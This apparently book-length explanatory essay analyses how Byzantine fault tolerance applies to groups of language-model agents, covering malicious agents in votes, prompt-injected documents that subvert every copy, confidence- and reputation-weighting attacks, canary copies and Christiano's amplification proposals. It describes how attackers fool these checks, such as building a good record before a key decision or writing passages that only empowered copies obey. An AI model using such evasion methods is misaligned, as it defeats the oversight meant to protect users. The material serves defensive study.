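Suppose an attacker takes over the servers running six of the seven copies of a language model and changes their recommendations. The attacker wins the vote, but one honest witness who can rerun the model exactly can prove that all six servers misreported its output.

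If the attacker instead hides an instruction in the document, the witness runs the same model on the same document and gets the same harmful recommendation. Every copy passes the check, because PeerReview defines correct behaviour as whatever the reference program does. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this limit as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law, since an action can comply with a protocol's specification and still defeat its purpose.

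Using a different model as the reference wouldn't solve the problem. That model would word its recommendations differently even when the copies were working properly, so a mismatch would no longer prove a fault.

The signed log is still useful because it preserves the document and can show which node sent it. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could replace the replay with another test, such as comparing the log with a formal specification or, after a disputed election, examining it in court. If the seven copies approve invoices, for example, an auditor could check each approval against the company's orders. This would catch a payment for goods that nobody ordered, though perhaps only after the company had paid.

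## Experiments with malicious members among language-model agents

The theory of Byzantine faults fits AI systems best when several agents work on an honest question and an attacker controls only some of them. An agent here is a running language model that exchanges messages with others. For example, if several companies each contribute an agent to a joint task, one agent may be working against the rest. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that groups of seven agents often still gave good answers with six malicious members, far more than the one-third bound allows. The significance of this result depends on how the six malicious agents behaved.

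### Answers that vary and agents that change their minds

In state machine replication, a replica whose output differs from the others' is faulty. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that a correct agent can reason differently from its peers.

A system can use another language model to group equivalent short answers before a vote. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instructs a judge model to accept abbreviations and spelling variants but reject a different date or number. The judge then acts as a trusted voter, and its mistakes affect every decision.

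Explanations are harder to compare. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to catch malicious agents that vote like the honest ones but give corrupted reasons. They converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and accepted the explanation if the vector's direction was within 0.65 radians of a central direction. A tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away, while typical attacks were 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. When set to reject 5 per cent of honest explanations, the filter caught at most 8 per cent of attacks. Comparing the words themselves caught 38 to 80 per cent. A stricter output format made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike.

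Xu and colleagues also found an attack on their own protocol. Eight honest agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Five say it is insufficient and three say it supports the claim. Two malicious agents, well under a third of the ten, vote with the three to create a tie, which the published tie-break rule resolves in favour of "support". The five votes for "support" are enough for a quorum, so the protocol certifies the verdict that most honest agents rejected. The remedy was to require a lead of at least one vote.

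Agents can also change their answers, whereas a quorum's decision in PBFT is final because honest replicas do not take back their votes. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, showed agents one another's reasoning and counted how often they switched. Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer on 64 of 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, changed only one answer. Because agents in a majority may switch in the next round, their protocol can require support to last for several rounds before it accepts an answer. The protocol accounts for agents that crash, but not for agents that lie.

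An agent that readily accepts good arguments may also accept bad ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that eloquent but incorrect arguments can win. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that even an honest agent, if weaker, can lead a stronger one to give worse answers than it would have given alone. Discussion may also add little to a vote. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared five GPT-4o agents that read one another's reasoning with five that only reconsidered their own answers. Over 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35 per cent of the time in both cases, though the discussion used 57 per cent more tokens.

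### Failing to agree without a traitor

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of these numbers, and none had a reason to prefer one over another. A short program could reach agreement after a single exchange, for example by having every agent adopt the first agent's number.

Groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents agreed on a valid number in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs, even though none of the agents was malicious. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Merely telling the larger model that there might be traitors reduced its success from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Success fell further when the researchers added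 one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The groups failed much more often by timing out, a loss of liveness, than by agreeing on an invalid number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. By the classical bound, a suitable algorithm could tolerate seven attackers alongside these 15 agents. In one set of ten runs, the agents agreed seven times without attackers and only once with two. The researchers then used an ordinary program to filter the proposals before each agent saw them, discarding as many from the top and from the bottom as there were attackers. With this filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs with two attackers.

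The filter kept working even with more than seven attackers. Anand and Pappas explain that their attackers pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the range that honest members propose. The filter also works only on answers that can be put in order, which rules out draft letters, for example.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

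Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in six network shapes, including a chain, a star and a complete network, in which every agent talks to every other. They tested the groups on school arithmetic from GSM8K and on XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, which an agent should answer. With six malicious agents in a complete network, the group was right on 90 per cent of the GSM8K questions and 80 per cent of the XSTest questions. In a star with a malicious agent at the centre, the XSTest figure fell to 10 per cent.

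These malicious agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini, but they had the same instructions to be helpful and solve the problem, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. The researchers picked ten questions per task on which the weaker model tended to do badly. Even so, in the complete network, 62.9 per cent of the agents' first answers to the arithmetic questions were right. This is an average of 4.4 of the seven agents, so a plain majority vote would often have succeeded. The "traditional agents" in the comparison had fixed answers, and the malicious ones were always wrong.

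A second experiment used questions on which, on average, only one of the seven agents was right at first. The honest agent ran Llama 3.1 and the six malicious ones ran the older Llama 3. A classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and gave more weight to answers with higher estimates. In the complete network, all seven agents ended with the right answer every time. This result required the six malicious agents to allow an honest measurement of their confidence and then adopt the honest agent's answer, neither of which a real attacker would do.

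These experiments show that a strong model's answer can prevail over those of six weaker models if all of them cooperate, but they provide no evidence about whether it would prevail if the six were malicious.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Zheng and colleagues' method gives more confident agents more influence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

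Suppose six honest agents answer 476 with a confidence of 0.95, and one attacker answers 500 with a confidence of 1. The honest agents all switch to 500 in the first step. Even if they did not, 500 would win in the second step, because its average confidence is 1, compared with 0.95 for 476. The attacker therefore has more power than in an ordinary vote, which the honest agents would win six to one.

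Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this attack. Their attacker always reported a confidence of 1 and sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with their own, in which agents ignore what senders report about themselves. Each agent solves the problem, then scores its own answer and those it receives on a scale from 0 to 1. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only if they score below its own, and reconsiders its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

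The table gives the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents before and after they communicated in a complete network of seven agents. In the first three rows, the other two honest agents ran a weaker model.

| Task and strong model | Attackers | Weighting by reported confidence | Scoring by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
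| AIME 2025 (mathematics), Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics), GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Recipient scoring limits the damage, but in these four tests the strong agents would have done slightly better without communicating. Weaker agents gained more; on MATH, for example, their accuracy rose from 26 to 34 per cent. In a separate test with small open models, the strong agents also improved, from 68 to 72 per cent. With seven agents and six rounds, the method calls a language model 91 times per question.

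An answer to an unrelated question is also easy to reject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this one kind of attack and that the method depends on the agents' ability to judge answers. An overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. A more capable attacker could send a plausible solution with one subtle error, and an agent prone to the same error might score it highly.

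### Votes weighted by reputation

Another approach gives more weight to agents that have done well in the past. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes one such system, Trusted MultiLLMN, in which a proposal passes once its supporters hold more than two thirds of the total weight.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) measured the benefit of weighting each agent by its track record. With three malicious agents and questions from GSM8K, this weighting raised the accuracy of a group running Llama 3.2 from 23 to 42 per cent. The accuracy of a group running Qwen2.5, with a different team structure, rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent.

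An attacker has to earn a good record, but it can do so by behaving well until an important decision comes up. Suppose an attacker controls three of seven agents and runs them on a better model than the other four. If good answers have raised their weights to 3 each while the honest agents have a weight of 1 each, the attacker holds 9 of the 13 units of weight, more than two thirds, and can pass any proposal. With weighted votes, the one-third limit applies to the weight the attacker controls, not to the number of agents. Frequent updates would reduce the attacker's weight only after the first bad decision, which may be too late.

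### Separate judges and inspectors

In Jo and Park's system, some agents write answers and others evaluate them. The evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and the system combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. It then chooses the answer with the highest combined score.

One experiment tested a system that uses the geometric median to combine evaluators' scores. It used a single question with ten answers, one of them from a malicious agent. Eight evaluators were honest, while the malicious evaluators gave full marks to the malicious answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, but chose the malicious answer with seven. Those seven were a minority of the 15 evaluators, but their scores were identical while the honest ones varied, and a tight cluster strongly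 pulls the geometric median towards it.

Jo and Park simulated malicious answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers, which made the malicious answer easy to spot. The honest evaluators gave it between 0 and 39 points out of 100. The evaluators were less reliable with ordinary mistakes. One wrong answer from an honest agent got a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6. An attacker who imitated an honest mistake might therefore need fewer accomplices.

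On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the system got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods that vote on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park estimated those two scores without running the votes. They assumed that a two-thirds vote would accept the answer ranked about a third of the way down the list, and that a simple majority would accept the middle one.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, credits Jo and Park with a proof about agents whose outputs vary at random, but their paper contains no such proof. The survey also lists their paper twice, once with different co-authors.

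The way a team divides its work also affects how well it tolerates faulty members. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) automatically inserted mistakes into agents' messages. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams where one agent directed two others who could talk to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another's work and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors. The inspector must itself be trusted, and these experiments do not show what happens if an attacker controls it.

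### Why the one-third bound still holds

The one-third bound concerns the strongest possible attack, so a system can survive a particular attack with a third or more of its members malicious without contradicting it, especially if the attackers are just weak models or send answers to the wrong question. Some newer studies use attackers that argue, though these may not be the strongest possible either. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) places a malicious insider in a debate with three honest agents, one of which has a suggestible personality. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) measures how often honest agents give up a correct answer that they all started with.

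Most of these tasks also let honest agents check the answer, which the generals could not do. A lieutenant can't work out alone what the commander ordered, but an agent can solve an arithmetic problem without asking anyone. If six of seven agents are malicious, the honest one can ignore them and still be right, and there is no other honest agent for it to disagree with. The difficulty remains for a user who receives seven answers and doesn't know which agent is honest. If the six malicious agents all submit the same wrong answer and claim full confidence, neither counting votes nor comparing confidence scores will identify the right one, so the user has to check the answers some other way.

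The number games also ruled out equivocation, because each attacker had to send the same proposal to every agent it was connected to. If every agent is connected to every other, honest agents that apply one fixed rule to the same list will reach the same result, however many entries are false. The language models failed because they did not follow a fixed rule. Jo and Park allow attackers to send conflicting messages, but they assume signatures and a network with deadlines. Under those assumptions, the classical limit on malicious members is one half when users take the majority result, so tolerating six malicious evaluators out of 14 is within that limit.

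The one-third bound matters again when agents have to coordinate on something they can't work out separately. Suppose three agents must all order from the same supplier, have two acceptable suppliers to choose from, and communicate only by unsigned private messages. If one agent is malicious, they are in the same position as the three generals, and better reasoning does not help.

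## Whether copies of one AI model can protect each other from a bad input

An attacker who writes the document that every copy reads doesn't need to control any of the copies beforehand. The case for relying on several copies anyway rests on three premises:

1. Each copy rarely fails.
2. On any given input, most copies do not fail.
3. The copies that have not failed can recognise a good answer.

The first premise is about the average over inputs, while the second is about each input separately. Suppose a model fails on one document in a million, but fails on it every time. Its average failure rate is tiny, so the first premise is true. But an attacker who finds that document can send it to seven copies and make them all fail, so the second premise is false. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, any input is either easy for all identical programs or hard for all of them.

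Designers often assume the second premise. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a voting system for language models, assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors and that each run is wrong less than half the time.

Redundancy works extremely well when such assumptions hold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini play Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received a fixed strategy and the current position, and chose only the next move. For each move, the system kept sampling until one option was three votes ahead of every other, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake. If a single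 call is wrong once in 1,000 and errors are independent, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move.

Even in this puzzle, a few positions had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away overlong and badly formatted answers because they were more likely to be wrong and tended to recur on the same moves. These errors occurred even though nobody was searching, as an attacker would, for positions that would defeat the vote.

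### A vote among five copies

Suppose five copies each sample an answer independently, and each fails on a particular input with probability q. The majority fails if at least three copies do, which has probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Chance that one copy fails on this input | Majority of 5 fails | Majority of 15 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

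Adding copies to a vote makes the more likely result even more likely, as it does when the voters are separately written programs. Copies added to outvote a rare mistake therefore also make an attack more reliable if it usually works on a single copy.

Average accuracy can hide the fact that voting makes some attacks more likely to succeed. If each copy fails on 1 per cent of its attempts at any ordinary document, a majority of five fails about once in 100,000 times. A company that tested only ordinary documents would conclude that voting had made its system a thousand times more reliable, even though an attack that worked 80 per cent of the time against one copy would now work 94 per cent of the time. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that average accuracy can also change direction as the number of votes grows. In one example, a model has an 80 per cent chance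 of being right on three fifths of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest. Its accuracy rises from 60 per cent with one vote to 63 per cent with five, then falls back towards 60 per cent as more votes are added.

### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Paul Christiano posed two problems about building a trustworthy AI system out of many weaker agents. He expected that combining agents would itself make failures more common. If a task needs ten agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, and any failure spoils the result, the team fails almost 10 per cent of the time.

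Reliability amplification is the problem of reversing this effect. Christiano treats each agent as a random draw that is well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. His scheme draws three agents, lets them discuss a decision and asks each to propose an action. The agents then hold an approval vote, where each can support any number of proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most support.

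If ε is 1 per cent, two or more of the three agents are adversaries about 0.03 per cent of the time (3ε²), which the scheme can't protect against. Exactly one is an adversary about 3 per cent of the time. If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad, the system picks the adversary's proposal in a third of these cases, so it fails about 1 per cent of the time, about as often as a single agent. If they always recognise the bad proposal, the system fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Christiano called this reduction, from ε to about ε², the best case. He expected a smaller gain in practice, but any real advantage over guessing would help because the system could repeat the procedure with groups in place of single agents.

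Christiano described three differences from an ordinary majority vote that make his problem harder:

- There may be no unique right answer. Suppose an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one of them, nothing singles out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.
- The agents need roughly equal abilities. A much cleverer adversary could steer the vote towards whichever of the honest proposals has a flaw that the honest agents are unable to see. Copies of one model meet this condition better than a mixed group does.
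- Agents that spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to think about their own.

A series of decisions is harder still, because the three agents may each have a different plan. Once the system takes the first step of one plan, perhaps only the agent that made it can continue it, and the others can't take over if that agent fails. The agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

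A reader objected that the scheme needs agents to fail independently and that combining three identical agents would be useless. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs independent failures. He defines a well-behaved agent as one that behaves well on every input, so the scheme does not address inputs that defeat nearly every agent. Another reader pointed out that the vote would make failure more likely on such inputs.

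Whether copies of one model fail independently depends on the cause of the failure. If one copy fails because of an unlucky random choice of words, the others will probably avoid the failure because each copy chooses its words separately. But a flaw that training left in the weights is present in every copy, so three copies protect against it no better than one.

### Security amplification

Christiano's second problem, security amplification, deals with inputs on which almost every copy fails. The goal is to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. In *universality and security amplification*, he illustrates the difference with many copies of himself working together. On one day in a million, a copy might feel an urge to do harm, and the others could keep it in check. But a clever argument might persuade a copy to sabotage the work, and the same argument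 would also persuade the other copies that saw it.

He measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of inputs that are bad. A solution also has to work when the defenders don't know which inputs are bad, because the attacker may be cleverer than they are.

### Recognising a good answer

The third premise matters whenever copies judge one another's proposals. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. As with separately written programs, this depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent of them. If the correlation is 1, as it is for two copies that always judge alike, both accept the same 10 per cent, so the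 second copy catches none of the first's mistakes.

Using a different model as the judge gives only limited protection. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activations, this share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Accuracy varied so much between models that it mattered more than their family.

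Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. When Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to the models' written answers, it exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check could not detect the mistake. An attacker who persuades every copy of a falsehood could produce the same pattern.

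### Relying on random sampling

Random sampling helps a majority vote only if each copy is more likely than not to handle the input correctly, and the copies' responses may vary little.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of about 10,900 Americans and asked how each had voted in a presidential election. They ran every profile five times, and all five answers matched for more than 99 per cent of the people. For the 2020 election, the model was wrong about roughly 15 per cent of voters, so nearly all its wrong answers were unanimous. Many of these errors were unavoidable, because a profile doesn't determine a vote, but the experiment shows that resampling this model rarely changes its answer. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave five identical answers for 84 to 90 per cent of the people. For both models, the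 majority answer from five runs was no more accurate than a single run for the racial or ethnic group with the largest error.

A system could instead require all five copies to approve a risky action. An attack that works on each copy 80 per cent of the time would then succeed 33 per cent of the time instead of 94 per cent. But an attacker who can keep trying needs about three attempts on average. The rule also blocks legitimate actions. If each copy independently rejects 5 per cent of them by mistake, the group rejects 23 per cent.

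### Changing the wording or the context

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording a question when a model keeps failing on one phrasing. This makes sense for accidental errors, which may disappear when the words change. But *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that rewording the user's question gave little protection from instructions that attackers had hidden in documents, and none once the attacker expected the rewording.

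Faithfully rewording the document itself may leave the attack intact. A language model that does the rewording also has to read the document, and the text may subvert that model.

The copies could also have different instructions. For example, one could look for reasons to pay an invoice and another for reasons to refuse. This makes an attack harder because the same passage has to work under several sets of instructions. But an attacker who knows or guesses the instructions can test a passage against all of them before sending it, so the protection depends partly on keeping the instructions secret.

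### Using different models

Different models have different weights, so a passage that subverts one may fail on another. Most of the evidence on how alike they are comes from ordinary questions, on which they make many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k votes with average correlation ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these nine were worth

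9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The result hardly changed when Kohli varied the prompt or the amount of randomness. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, because a third of the items were those people disagreed on most.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the pairwise correlations predicted. Any system that chooses one of these models' answers can therefore reach at most 94.8 per cent accuracy on this set. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like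 a failure of every model.

Sometimes one model has the right answer and the others outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

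Deliberate attacks also carry over between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition with 13 models. Inputs that had subverted the most robust model worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, and reruns on the same model often succeeded at least half the time. Mixing models therefore offers some protection, but an attack that works on most of them more than half the time is still likely to win a majority vote.

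### Sending in a canary copy

A canary copy with no real power to act reads the document first, while an ordinary program monitors what the canary tries to do. If the canary's job is to summarise an invoice and it tries to make a payment instead, the system discards the document. Using identical copies helps here, because a document that subverts the working copy will probably subvert the canary too.

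Suppose an attack works on each copy 80 per cent of the time, independently, and the program always notices when the canary misbehaves. The attack succeeds only if the canary resists it and the working copy does not, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. The canary would always expose an attack that worked every time. The attacker does best with an attack that works half the time, which gets through in 25 per cent of cases. With two canaries, the attacker's best chance falls to about 15 per cent.

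These figures apply only to misbehaviour that a program can recognise. Like a canary request, a canary copy gives no warning if its answer is wrong but plausible, such as a recommendation to pay a false invoice. The canary copy must also appear to have the same powers as the working copy, or the attacker could write a passage that affects only copies able to do damage.

### Splitting the reading among copies

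Voting, sampling and canaries all give at least one copy the whole document. Meta-execution, Christiano's proposal for security amplification, instead divides both the input and the reasoning among many copies. Each copy reads a piece it can understand and decides what to do with it, so the group may reach a different answer from a copy that read everything. Secret sharing also splits the input, but the servers compute exactly what the model would have written.

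In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy learns only that it has a sentence made up of a list of words. Each word is represented by another copy, which has seen that word and can answer questions about it. The first copy might work out that the sentence says someone is not doing some activity, without learning which activity. The copies can also vary their questions at random, to make it harder for an attacker to steer one of them into reconstructing the phrase.

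Christiano argues that this could improve security if some range of questions is simple enough that none of them can subvert a copy, and if the group can keep breaking harder questions down until every piece is in that range. He proposes measuring a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up when a well-meaning person invents questions at random. A question that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Splitting a question reduces complexity if each piece could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" might be part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. If a question is split into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

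Defenders could test the simplest questions directly. Christiano was thinking mainly of human judges, and estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions in a year. He thought a more focused search could easily check for attacks as rare as one in 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe relying on questions that simple, but not on ones as rare as one in 10³⁰. With automated testing at 1,000 tests a second, attackers and defenders alike can now run 100 million tests in about 28 hours.

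A persuasive but false argument is harder to defend against than a magic phrase, because its force doesn't depend on particular words. The copies would have to judge abstractly whether a conclusion follows from two premises, without reading them all together. Christiano could not rule out an argument that remained convincing at every level of abstraction. Even if every copy behaves well, the group may still cause harm, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan that no copy has seen as a whole.

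Splitting the work also loses abilities that don't break down into steps. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the case of a translator who has learned French from many examples and can't explain how. If no copy may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may have to look up each word in a dictionary. A group that assesses contracts could lose accuracy in the same way, since a clause's meaning often depends on another clause several pages away.

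Christiano admitted that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure. He later added a note to his proposal saying he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work.
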